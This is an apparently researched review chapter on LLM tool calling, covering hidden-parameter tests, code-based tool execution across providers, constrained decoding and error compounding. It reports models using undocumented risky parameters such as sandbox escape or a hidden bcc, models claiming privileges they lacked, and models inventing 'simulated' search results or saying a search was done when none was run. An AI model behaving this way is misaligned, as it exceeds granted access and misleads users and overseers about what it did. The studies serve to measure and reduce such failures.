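Models might also invent parameters because a task requires something the documented tool can't do. *HALLPERM*, a benchmark that Alam, Ahad and colleagues presented at an AAAI symposium in 2026, was designed to provoke this with six tools, each with two schemas. The model saw the documented schema, while the actual schema contained extra parameters that the server would silently accept. For example, the documented schema for `run_code` had only `code`, but the actual one also had `sandbox`, `network_access` and `fs_write`. `manage_files` had a hidden `delete`, and `send_message` a hidden `bcc`. A weather tool with no risky hidden parameters served as a control.

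The requests could be met only with a hidden parameter, such as one for running code outside the sandbox, the closed environment that keeps code away from other files. Each request came in four styles: a direct order, a description of the problem, a few words, and an urgent plea about a server that was down. One system prompt told the model to try its best with the tool even if the task needed a capability the schema didn't show. A hardened version told it to use only listed parameters and to inform the user if those weren't enough.

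In 768 tests of 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, six calls (0.78%) contained a risky hidden parameter. Four were to `send_message` and two to `manage_files`. All six came from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the eight commercial models had none. The rate was 0.93% under the first system prompt and 0.60% under the hardened one, but with so few calls the difference is weak evidence that the instruction helped.

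The count is also a minimum for invented parameters in general, because it covers only names on the hidden list. A call with a guessed name like `no_sandbox`, which was not on the list, would not have counted.

In 65.95% of the tests, however, the text that models wrote alongside their calls claimed or implied a privilege that the tool had not granted. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, sent `run_code` an ordinary call with only the `code` parameter but told the user that the code would run outside the sandbox. A real server would have run it inside the sandbox. Such claims rose slightly with the hardened prompt, from 64.6% to 67.3%. Alam and colleagues call this a safety illusion, because a check of the parameters finds nothing wrong.

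The 66% figure is weaker evidence than the 0.78%. A keyword filter selected responses containing phrases such as "outside the sandbox", and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged them. The rate for `run_code` was 100%, even though outright refusals were among the most common responses in the study. Refusals may well mention the sandbox, so the judge may have counted some of them as claims. Alam and colleagues also ran each configuration only once and had no working server behind the tools. Their results are good evidence that strong models rarely use dangerous undocumented parameters, even under pressure, but only rough evidence of how often models misdescribe their calls.

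### Supplying what the model lacks

The simplest remedy for missing information is to ask for it, but models often don't ask when they should. Wang and colleagues therefore moved part of the decision into ordinary code. Their model writes a call at every turn and leaves unknown fields blank. A program checks the call against the tool's definition and prompts a question about any gaps. If a user of the calendar assistant wrote only "Move my meeting with Ana", the model would leave `start` blank and the assistant would ask for a time. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to work this way and another to decide when to ask without this check. In 100 conversations judged by people, the first completed 84% of the tasks and the second 68%.

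This works only if the model leaves the field blank instead of guessing, and a program that looks for blanks won't detect that Ana is in two meetings on Thursday. Questions also take up the user's time, and an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. If a tool such as `find_events` can supply the value, the agent does better to look it up first.

Teaching models to decline can make them worse at ordinary tool tasks. When Yin and colleagues told their reasoning-trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given, its hallucination rate in the no-tool test fell only from 90% to 88%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered the rate to 56%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks dropped from 0.45 to 0.34. Finished models show a similar trade-off. In tests by Yu and colleagues, refusals made up 34% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, while wrong tools and missing information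 made up 8%. For Grok 4, those shares were 4% and 24%.

Better descriptions can prevent these errors before the model makes a call. In *SilentProbe*, listing the department names in the schema as an enum cut failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. Seeing the permitted terms was enough, without any improvement in the models' reasoning. *SilentProbe* also advises showing fewer parameters, since some models fill in every field they can see. The researchers work for the company whose platform carried the test calls, a conflict of interest they disclose, but the effect is large and simple to check.

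An enum can't express every convention. A schema can require a string for a due date without specifying whether to write `2026-12-10` or `10 Dec`, and it gives little indication of which optional fields belong together. Anthropic therefore lets developers attach example inputs to a tool's definition. In November 2025 it reported that examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90% in internal testing. Anthropic did not publish the tasks or name the model, so the gain may differ for other tools.

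Examples are better for showing a model the format of a value than for showing which values are permitted. In *SilentProbe*, the example for the department field misled every model, because it showed what a department name looked like but not what the other valid names were. A developer whose field permits 18 values should list all 18.

Some wrong values will still get through, but software with access to a model's internal activations may catch some of them. Yeats and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from those activations whether a finished call was wrong. The probes detected wrong values as well as malformed calls, and worked better on larger models. But when set to catch 90% of the bad calls from models with 70 billion parameters, the probes also flagged about a third of the good ones.

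## The case for calling tools by writing code

A probe can flag a wrong value only after the model has written it. Supporters of calling tools through code would rather let a script pass values from one call to the next, so that the model writes fewer of them.

Advocates of code also argue that training prepares models better for writing code than for making tool calls. In *Code Mode*, a September 2025 Cloudflare post, Varda and Pai point out that models are trained on code from millions of open-source projects, whereas most of the tool calls in their training data are contrived examples written by the models' developers. They compare asking a model to work through tool calls to giving Shakespeare a month of Mandarin lessons and then asking him to write a play in it. They also object that the output of each call has to go through the model "just to be copied over to the inputs of the next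 call".

Anthropic gave an example that November in which an agent downloads a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer record in Salesforce. With JSON calls, the model reads the whole transcript as the result of the first call and writes it out again as an argument to the second, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A script can instead pass the transcript from one tool to the other in a variable. In *Code execution with MCP*, a comment on Anthropic's post, Willison (2025) adds that he had already stopped using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with coding agents because he found that command-line programs and code libraries worked better.

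### From CodeAct to the large providers

Researchers were already using models to write programs that controlled robots, played Minecraft or answered questions about images. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticised most of this work because the model wrote the whole program at once and could not adjust it after seeing a result. Their design, CodeAct, gives the model a Python interpreter. The model writes some code, the interpreter runs it, and the model reads the output or error message before writing more. Because the tools are Python functions, the model can combine them with loops, conditions and existing software packages.

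Wang and colleagues tested code as a format for tool calls on 17 models from 2022 and 2023. One experiment allowed only a single call per task, so loops and variables couldn't help. The model had to write something like `AddAgenda(content="Meeting with John", time="2023-10-26 09:00:00")`, or give the same information as a JSON object or a line of text. Code was the best format for 8 of the 17 models. But the strongest model, GPT-4-1106-preview, got 83% of the calls right in JSON and 77% in code. The researchers suspect that the makers of commercial models had trained them specifically on JSON.

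The other experiment had 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools, and it allowed at most ten exchanges per task. GPT-4-1106-preview solved 74% with code, 54% with text and 52% with JSON. It averaged 5.5 exchanges with code and 7.6 with JSON. The paper's headline gain of up to 20 percentage points corresponds to this model's lead with code over text. But Claude Instant 1 solved only 21% with code and 32% with JSON, and no open model solved more than 16% in any format.

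The same model did better with JSON on single calls and much better with code on longer tasks. This suggests that code helped because of loops and variables, not because the model was familiar with code. Some of the JSON failures may have occurred only because JSON used up the ten allowed exchanges faster.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, turned the idea into a small library called smolagents. InfoQ covered its release in *Hugging Face Smolagents is a Simple Library to Build LLM-Powered Agents* (January 2025). The library's `CodeAgent` acts by writing code and can run it in a sandbox such as a Docker container, according to Hugging Face's *smolagents*. The library also has a `ToolCallingAgent`, which writes tool calls in JSON. Hugging Face's *Writing actions as code snippets or JSON blobs* describes JSON as the standard approach at OpenAI, Anthropic and many other providers.

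Providers soon let models call tools through code as well as JSON. Anthropic released programmatic tool calling as a beta on 24 November 2025, in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, and named Cloudflare's Code Mode among its inspirations. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI released its version on 9 July 2026 with the GPT-5.6 models, and the GPT-6 models support it too. Cloudflare (2026) turned Code Mode on by default in March for its MCP portals, which give agents one entrance to many tool servers. In June, however, Cloudflare's *Code Mode* documentation still called the feature experimental and urged caution in production.

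### How a script reaches a tool

All these systems start by presenting each tool as a function. Cloudflare translates the tool's schema into a declaration in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, and copies the descriptions into comments. For `update_event` it would look roughly like this:

```ts
/** Change the time or length of an existing event. */
update_event: (input: {
  /** An id returned by find_events */
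  event_id: string;
  start: string;
  duration_minutes: number;
  /** Email the attendees. Default: false */
  notify?: boolean;
}) => Promise<UpdateEventOutput>;
```

Programmers call such a function a stub. It has a name and typed inputs but none of the tool's code. When a script calls the stub, it sends a request out of the sandbox and waits for the answer. The translation loses some detail. TypeScript has no integer type, so the length can be any number, and the date-time format disappears.

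A script also needs to know what the tool will return. With JSON calls, the model reads each result before using it, but a script has to name the result's fields before the model has seen any. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* therefore lets developers add an `output_schema` to a tool. Since this describes an object, suppose that `find_events` now returns its list in a field called `events`:

```json
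"output_schema": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "events": {"type": "array", "items": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "event_id": {"type": "string"},
        "title": {"type": "string"},
        "start": {"type": "string"},
        "duration_minutes": {"type": "integer"}
      }
    }}
  }
},
"allowed_callers": ["programmatic"]
```

OpenAI advises against calling a tool from a script if the developer doesn't know the shape of its result in advance. Many existing tools may have this problem. In Varda and Pai's example, the generated declarations type every output as `any`, so the model doesn't get the outputs' field names.

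The last line of the definition above controls who may call the tool. With `["direct"]`, the default, only the model can call it, in the usual way. With `["programmatic"]`, only a script can, and a developer can also list both. The rest of OpenAI's process runs as follows:

1. The application sends its request with the tool definitions and switches on programmatic tool calling.
2. The model writes a script in JavaScript, which appears in the response as a `program` item.
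3. OpenAI runs the script in a new, isolated copy of V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. The script has no direct network access, no general file system, no installable packages and no memory of earlier scripts. It can reach other systems only through the tools that the developer has enabled.
4. At a call to one of the developer's functions, the script pauses. The application receives a `function_call` item with the tool's name, its arguments and a `caller` field that identifies the script. It checks the arguments and permissions, runs the function, and returns the result with the same `caller`, so that OpenAI can resume the right script. This can happen several times.
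5. The script sends its final output through a function called `text` or `image`. The model reads this output and answers the user.

Each call still reaches the application as a JSON object, but the runtime builds that object from the script's variables, so the model doesn't write it token by token.

Anthropic and Cloudflare use the same basic design but differ in the details. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* and Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describe the current versions.

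| | Cloudflare | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | JavaScript | Python | JavaScript |
| Sandbox | New isolated runtime for each run | Container | New isolated runtime for each run |
| Memory between scripts | None in the sandbox; a separate log records calls | Persists if the developer reuses the container | None |
| What the model reads | The script's final result | Printed output | Text or images the script emits |

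Anthropic's script also pauses at each call, but it raises an error if no result arrives within about four minutes. To allow for slow human approvals, Cloudflare stops the script when a call needs one. Once the user approves, it reruns the script from the beginning, supplying the recorded results of calls that have already completed.

Keeping the script apart from the application has security benefits too. Cloudflare adds access keys outside the sandbox, so the model can't write code that leaks them. Data also reaches the model only if the script outputs it, so a script could move customers' email addresses from a spreadsheet to a sales system without the model reading them.

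### Moving Ana's meeting both ways

With JSON tool calling, the model runs three times: once to call `find_events`, once to pick the budget meeting over the company all-hands and copy its id and length into a call to `update_event`, and once to reply to the user.

With programmatic tool calling, it could write this script instead:

```js
const date = "2026-12-10";
const { events } = await tools.find_events({ date, attendee: "Ana" });
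const matches = events.filter(e => e.title.includes("Ana"));

if (matches.length === 1) {
  const meeting = matches[0];
  const result = await tools.update_event({
    event_id: meeting.event_id,
    start: date + "T15:00:00Z",
    duration_minutes: meeting.duration_minutes
  });
  text(JSON.stringify(result));
} else {
  text(JSON.stringify(events));
}
```

The application still answers two calls, but the model runs only twice, once to write the script and once to reply.

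| | JSON tool calls | One script |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 3 | 2 |
| Calls the application runs | 2 | 2 |
| Values the model copies from a result | 2 (id, length) | 0 |
| Values the model takes from the request | 3 (date, name, time) | 3 (date, name, time) |
| How the assistant picks the event | The model reads both events | A rule in the script |

As the last row shows, the saving requires the model to decide how to recognise Ana's meeting before it has seen the calendar. The rule works here because the title is "Budget: Ana and you". If it were "Budget review", the script would find no match and return both events. The model would then have to pick one, copy its id and length into a call, and reply, for a total of three passes, the same as with JSON. A careless script that took `events[0]` would move the right meeting only because it comes first in the list. OpenAI recommends direct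 calls by default for changes like this one.

The advantage is clearer in Anthropic's example, a question about which members of a 20-person team have exceeded their travel budgets. Answering it requires the list of members, the budget for each level of seniority and 20 sets of expenses, with 50 to 100 items in each. A script adds up the expenses, compares them with the budgets and returns the two or three people who are over budget.

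Anthropic says that putting 20 or more calls in one script saves at least 19 passes, but this assumes that the model would otherwise make one call at a time. A model can request several independent calls in one reply. It could get the team on its first pass, request all the expenses and budgets on its second and answer on its third, so the script might save only one pass. The script saves more by reducing what the model has to read. With JSON calls, more than 2,000 expense items enter the model's context, and it has to add them up itself.

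### Four claims that need separating

Supporters of code often claim that it reduces format errors, copying errors, passes and tokens. Some of these claims follow from the design, but the rest need to be tested by experiment.

The design removes one type of format error. Because the runtime produces the JSON for each call inside a script, the application never receives an object with a missing brace. But the model can still write `timezone: "Europe/London"` or `duration_minutes: "60"` in the script, and JavaScript passes both along without checking them. Anthropic's strict mode would block them in an ordinary call, but Anthropic doesn't support strict mode for tools that a script calls. We would therefore need measurements to know whether models make fewer of these mistakes in code. Varda and Pai report that agents can handle more tools, and more complex ones, through a TypeScript interface,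 but they give no figures. The single-call test by Wang and colleagues is weak support at best, since the strongest model did better with JSON, and providers have since had almost three more years to train models on tool calls.

The argument that code prevents copying errors is stronger. Within a script, a variable carries an id from one call to the next unchanged, however long it is. But how often models miscopy values still needs to be measured. Anthropic says only that they "may be more likely to make mistakes" with large documents or complex data. A script also doesn't help when the value never appeared in a result, as with the factory's bonding station. And OpenAI's runtime keeps nothing from one script to the next, so a model that needs an id again has to copy it into the new script or look it up again.

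If each of k calls depends on the result of the one before, JSON tool calling takes k + 1 passes, including the reply. A script takes two, provided the model can write every decision into it in advance and it works the first time. Each failed script adds at least one pass, and so does each result the model has to read before choosing the next call.

Token savings depend most on the task. The most impressive figure, Anthropic's drop from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes from loading only the tool definitions that the agent needs, which developers can also do with JSON calls. In another of Anthropic's examples, a tool that searches for other tools reduced the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700 without a script.

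Scripts save tokens by keeping intermediate results out of the model's context. At launch, Anthropic reported that average use on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. But the model has to write the script, and the one for Ana's meeting is several times as long as the two JSON calls it replaces. Anthropic's later tests range from about 38% fewer input tokens to about 8% higher cost, depending on the task. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* sensibly advises counting lower token use as an improvement only if the final answer is still good enough.

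### Sending code without JSON

Code Mode still relies on one ordinary tool call, the one that delivers the script. Cloudflare gives the model a single tool with one field, and the script goes into that field. When a model writes code inside a JSON string, it has to put a backslash before every quotation mark and replace every line break with a code. Even a one-line program gets harder to read:

```json
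{"code": "print(\"hello\")"}
```

When a model passes a long script as a JSON string, one missing backslash before a quotation mark can make the whole call unparseable. Wang and colleagues avoided this in CodeAct by having the model write its Python as plain text between two tags.

OpenAI offers something similar in its free-text custom tools. The developer gives the tool a name and a description but no input schema, and the model can send it any string. OpenAI's example is a `code_exec` tool that receives Python exactly as the model wrote it. Here the application runs the code, so the developer has to provide the sandbox.

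A developer can also give a custom tool a grammar, using a regular expression or a notation called Lark. OpenAI then applies constrained decoding to the string, so the developer can enforce a format without using JSON. For example, a tool that saves a time can require the form "August 7th 2025 at 10AM". OpenAI recommends keeping grammars simple. It may reject complicated ones, and a badly designed grammar can cause the model to produce long or repetitive text that follows the grammar but has the wrong content.

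## Does enforcing a schema make calls correct or only well formed?

The main worry about strict mode for ordinary JSON calls is also that they will have a valid format but the wrong content. Supporters of enforcement expect it to make calls reliable, while people more concerned with errors of meaning say it mostly hides mistakes. Researchers can test this by counting schema-valid calls and correct calls separately, with and without a mask. In experiments from 2026, validity rose to 100% or close to it, while correctness sometimes rose, sometimes stayed the same and sometimes fell.

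### Right values in the wrong form

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, including writing JSON records, extracting data from a receipt and calling functions. Each model did every task both without constraints and with each of two constrained decoding engines, Outlines and XGrammar. Both engines made every output valid.

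| Model | Valid, no mask | Valid, either engine | Accuracy, no mask | Accuracy, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Enforcement helped most on the receipt task. Without a mask, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as strings, such as `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"`, where the schema required numbers. The mask forced them to write numbers, which were correct, and their scores rose from 0 to 100%.

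Another task needed two calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, with or without a mask. The output was still valid because the schema required only that there be at least one call. The missing email accounts for all of the model's remaining shortfall under XGrammar. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan's score for function calls depends on whether the right functions and the required parameters are present, not on what the parameters contain, so the accuracy figures are somewhat inflated. There were also only 14 tasks, so a single failure changes a model's score by seven points.

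Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used a stricter measure, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares a call's function and arguments with an expected answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid JSON every time, and enforcing the schema left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. The method nearly guarantees this result, because it works by blocking invalid choices and has nothing to block when the model's own choices are all valid.

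Qwen3-8B had more room to improve, and enforcement raised its validity from 84.5% to 100% and its accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%. If enforcement didn't change the calls that were already valid, about a third of the repaired calls were correct, compared with about 60% of the others. The calls that the model malformed were apparently also more likely to have the wrong content.

The gains can be much larger when a model makes many format errors. Dang and Ermon tested Dream-7B, which fills in many positions at once and so can easily write pieces that don't fit together. On the Berkeley benchmark's user-contributed tasks, their enforcement method raised the model's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model chose the most likely tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random.

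### Fields the model cannot leave out

Enforcement can also turn a visible error into a silent one. If a user says only "Move my meeting with Ana", a model without a mask can leave out `start`, and the assistant can ask for a time. With a mask, once the model has begun the call, it has to fill in `start` with some time. The call then passes validation, and the meeting moves to a time the user didn't choose.

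If the schema allows `start` to be null, the model doesn't have to supply a value, and the application can ask the user when it sees null. OpenAI's strict mode needs the same workaround for optional fields. But this only helps if the model uses null, and some models in *SilentProbe* filled in every field regardless.

BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence* gives a more extreme example: an application asks for the contents of a receipt, but the user has uploaded a picture of an elephant. If the schema has fields only for a receipt, the model has no way to indicate that the image isn't one.

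The best evidence of forced filling comes from a schema on the final reply rather than on a tool call. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* tested six open-weight models with 20 to 397 billion parameters on business research, such as looking into a possible buyer. All six called a search tool in every run when they could reply freely. They never searched when the reply had to fit a JSON schema, because the schema blocks the tag that opens a tool call. Setting the interface to require a tool call didn't help.

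The models still had to fill in the reply. GPT-OSS-20B tended to return empty lists, which an application can easily detect. Qwen3.5-122B wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" as the buyer's background. In other replies, the models wrote in a field that a search was needed but did not run one. Letting the model finish its tool calls first and enforcing the schema in a second request restored searching to 100% of runs.

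### Declining to call

Sometimes the correct response is to call no tool, and a mask that permits only tool names makes this impossible. Adding "None" to the list allows it, but a model may still choose it less often than it would without the mask.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. He took 200 user requests and paired each with two lists of ten tools, one containing a suitable tool and one not. The models received the requests in English and in Korean. They answered under three conditions, always with the same prompt:

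- free text of up to 256 tokens
- free text that stopped at the end of the first line
- one line that had to be one of the ten tool names or "None"

The middle condition is needed because a grammar also determines where the output ends. Comparing only free text with masked text would mix any harm from cutting the answer short with the effect of the mask itself.

Switching from free text to the mask made the models better at picking a tool in all six combinations of model and language. It also made them worse at declining requests that no tool could answer in four of the six, with no clear change in the other two. The smallest model, working in English, became more likely to name a tool whether or not one was suitable, so its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 43.0% on requests that a tool could answer but fell from 65.0% to 35.5% on the rest.

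In Korean, stopping the same model after one line lowered its score by 20.0 points, and adding the mask raised it by 19.5, leaving a net change of only 0.5 points. Lee looked at 698 cases in which adding the mask to the one-line condition turned a wrong answer into a correct refusal. In 545 of them, the output without the mask had contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the mask mostly repaired unreadable output and did not improve the model's judgment.

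These results apply most directly to routers, small models that only pick a tool. An ordinary assistant usually generates text freely until it opens a tool call, so it is already committed to a tool call when the mask applies. Forcing a call on every turn is closer to Lee's setup, and worse if the tool list has no "None" option.

Without a mask, models also differ greatly in how reliably they avoid unnecessary calls. In Verma's tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were about equally accurate when a call was needed, but when no call was needed, Llama correctly made none 79% of the time and Mistral 46%.

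### When the mask changes the answer

The argument that enforcement harms a model's reasoning goes back to August 2024, when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that several models reasoned worse when they had to reply in JSON. One cause was the order of the fields. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before working anything out. On classification tasks, models often did as well in JSON mode as in free text, or better.

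Will Kurt of .txt, the company behind Outlines, disputed the paper's evaluations in *Say What You Mean* and called its claims "very serious accusations". Tam and colleagues' own results showed a milder effect for the newer GPT-4o mini. With a full schema enforced, it scored 91.7% on school mathematics, compared with 94.6% in free text, and 86.1% on the last-letter task, compared with 83.1% in free text.

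Another possible cause is that the schema is missing from the prompt. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (dylancastillo.co) reports that Google's Gemini scored 97% in free text on a task that involved tracking shuffled objects, but 86% when the schema was in the configuration and not in the prompt. In the second case, the mask was forcing the model into a format that the prompt had not described. Tool definitions do appear in the prompt, so ordinary tool calls should suffer less from this.

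Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, explain mathematically how a mask can lead a model to a worse answer. At each token, let α be the total probability that the model gives to the valid options. The mask divides the probability of each valid token by α. If the model would write a valid text z of T tokens with probability p(z), then with the mask on, the probability becomes

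p′(z) = p(z) / (α₁ α₂ … α_T)

The mask changes almost nothing when every α is close to 1, but if α is small at some point, the mask makes any text that passes through that point more likely, whether or not the text is good. In the earlier `notify` example, α was only 0.1 after the comma, so the mask made that field ten times as likely.

Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with a JSON object containing only the answer. The model would normally have started with a phrase such as "Ok", so the opening brace had a very low probability. With the mask on, it answered 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

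This account fits Lee's data on declining. The amount of first-token probability that the mask removed strongly predicted whether the model would do worse, but only when the mask removed more than about half. Lee did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is suggestive at most.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the damage comes from the mask, because asking for JSON in the prompt can also change the answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026; a different Lee) measured the two effects separately, as did studies by Verma and by Reddy and colleagues. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

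| Study | Models and tasks | Asking for the format | Adding the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open models, 3B to 32B; mathematics, science and logic in four formats | −3.9 on average | −1.6 on average |
| Reddy and colleagues | Six open models, 1B to 14B; competition mathematics | −5.2 to −0.2 | −27.6 to −9.4 |
| Verma | Three open models, 8B to 20B; school mathematics | −3.4 to +5.7 | −25.3 to −1.2 |

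One likely reason for the disagreement is that only some of the schemas left room for reasoning. Lee and colleagues' schemas had a reasoning field before the answer. Reddy and colleagues' example has only an answer field, so the mask stops a model from working through the problem first. The effect also depends on the model. In Verma's tests, the mask lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3 on the same tasks. The same Llama model lost nothing on tool calls.

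Many tool calls need little reasoning, because the model only has to copy values from the request or from an earlier result. But the model must work out some arguments, such as the date of "next Thursday" or the total of several refunds. In those cases, a mask that starts too early could do the same harm as in mathematics.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that enforcing a schema made a model get far fewer tool calls right, even though the task only required copying details from the request. Qwen2.5-1.5B received 200 requests to schedule a meeting, each giving the length, attendee, topic, date and time. When the prompt only asked for JSON, every call was schema-valid and 91.5% were correct. When Ray enforced the schema, every call was still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. In one case, the user asked for 30 minutes with Leo, and the model got the other details right but wrote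 `"duration_minutes": 180`, which a calendar would have accepted.

Reddy and colleagues' formula can't explain this drop. If a model nearly always writes valid calls on its own, its α values must be close to 1, and a mask that follows the schema exactly should change very little. Something else probably differed between the two runs. For example, the engine's grammar may have been stricter than the schema about spacing or the order of fields. All 104 incorrect calls under the mask had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other error, which also suggests a specific fault rather than a general loss of ability. Ray doesn't identify the cause, and he ran the calendar test on only one model, so the result is weak evidence that masks damage tool calls in general. It is still a good reason to check the values as well as the format after turning on a mask.

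Ray's broader tests had mixed results. He gave 1,000 short problems to each of three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, with and without enforcing a schema that had only an answer field. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% and lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But many of the correct answers given without enforcement were in malformed JSON that an application couldn't have used. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, did better with the schema enforced.

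### Draft first, then enforce

If the harm comes from making the model solve a problem and format the answer at the same time, it may help to separate the two. In Reddy and colleagues' method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first writes an answer in ordinary text, without a mask. The software then adds this draft to the prompt, and the model writes the final JSON with the mask on. The mask enforces the same rules as before, but the valid tokens now have a much higher probability because the prompt already contains the answer and the model only has to put it into JSON. A second, smaller model can do the formatting.

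For Ana's meeting, the draft might say, "The budget meeting is evt_4821. It lasts 60 minutes and moves to 3 pm on Thursday." The model would then only have to put these values into the fields of `update_event`.

When answers to school mathematics problems had to fit a JSON schema, drafting first raised accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 86.4% to 95.2% for one with 14 billion. The method beat plain masking for all six models on all four sets of mathematics and logic problems, but it didn't recover all the accuracy lost to masking. On competition mathematics, the largest model scored 76.0% in free text, 47.6% with the mask and 58.6% with a draft and the mask.

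Lee and colleagues tested a similar approach, in which the model answers freely and then reformats its answer in a second request. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. When the model instead reasoned privately before a single formatted reply, accuracy improved in 43 comparisons and worsened in 11. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes doing both steps in one pass, switching on the mask only when the model writes a trigger token.

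Many tool-calling systems already work much like this, because the model can reason or write text before it starts a call. The formal method is more likely to help where the output has to be JSON from the first token. It also requires a second round of generation, and Reddy and colleagues did not test it on tool calls.

A draft can only contain what the model knows or thinks of, so it wouldn't have supplied the identifier of the factory's bonding station. Chavan suggests that a draft could restore the missing second call, because a free draft would mention both the search and the email. That is possible, but Qwen3-0.6B left out the email even without a mask, so its draft might omit the email too.

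### What larger models change

Most of these experiments used small open models, for which it is well established that a mask fixes the format and that its effect on correctness depends on the model, the task and the schema. Results for stronger models are fewer but more reassuring. Lee and colleagues found that enforcing a JSON schema raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.3 points for Grok 4.1 Fast. For GPT-5.4 nano, the change ranged from −2.0 to +4.4 points depending on the task.

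GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points when the grammar was for XML, and it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in place of answers. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it to produce structured output mainly in JSON. A provider's training may therefore matter as much as the size of the model.

These three are their makers' smaller or faster models, and the tasks were reasoning problems. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, GPT-5.4-mini kept calling tools when a reply schema was enforced, while an open model with 397 billion parameters stopped. That test measured whether models called a tool, not whether the calls were correct. None of these studies gave the largest models of 2026 the same tool-calling tasks with strict mode on and off.

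If such models nearly always write valid calls, strict mode should make little difference to their accuracy. It matters more when they would otherwise break the schema. A mask would have forced GPT-5 to fill in every required parameter it left out in *AgentEscapeBench*, but it is unknown how often the values would have been right.

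## How much damage does one early mistake do at later steps?

A wrong value in an early call spoils that call and can spoil every later step that uses the value. This matters more in longer tasks, where small error rates can add up quickly.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose each step is correct with probability p, whatever happened before it, and nothing repairs a mistake. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n.

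| Correct steps (p) | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.97 | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Repairs improve these odds. Suppose p, the chance that a step is correct, is 0.95, half of the mistakes produce a visible error, and the model repairs 80% of those. The share of bad steps drops from 5% to 3%, so p rises to 0.97 and the chance of success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 54%.

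Most of the remaining mistakes are silent. If the model repaired every visible error, success would rise only to 60%, but halving the silent errors instead would raise it to 70%. Repair also helps less when a smaller share of errors is visible. In the count by Yeats and colleagues, a validator would have caught only about one in six of Qwen3-8B's errors on the Glaive requests. At that share, repairing 80% of the visible errors would raise success from 36% to 41%.

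### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, but tasks differ. If p is 0.99 for half of all tasks and 0.91 for the rest, the average is still 0.95, but 48% of 20-step tasks succeed instead of 36%.

It is hard to tell from success rates how the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success. Ord changed his mind in 2026, after newer analyses suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the risk can appear to fall even when it is constant within each task, if some tasks are harder than others.

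The same step can also be harder in a longer task. Zhao tested two open reasoning models on problems of two lengths and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the shared ones. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. A short test may therefore overestimate p for a long task.

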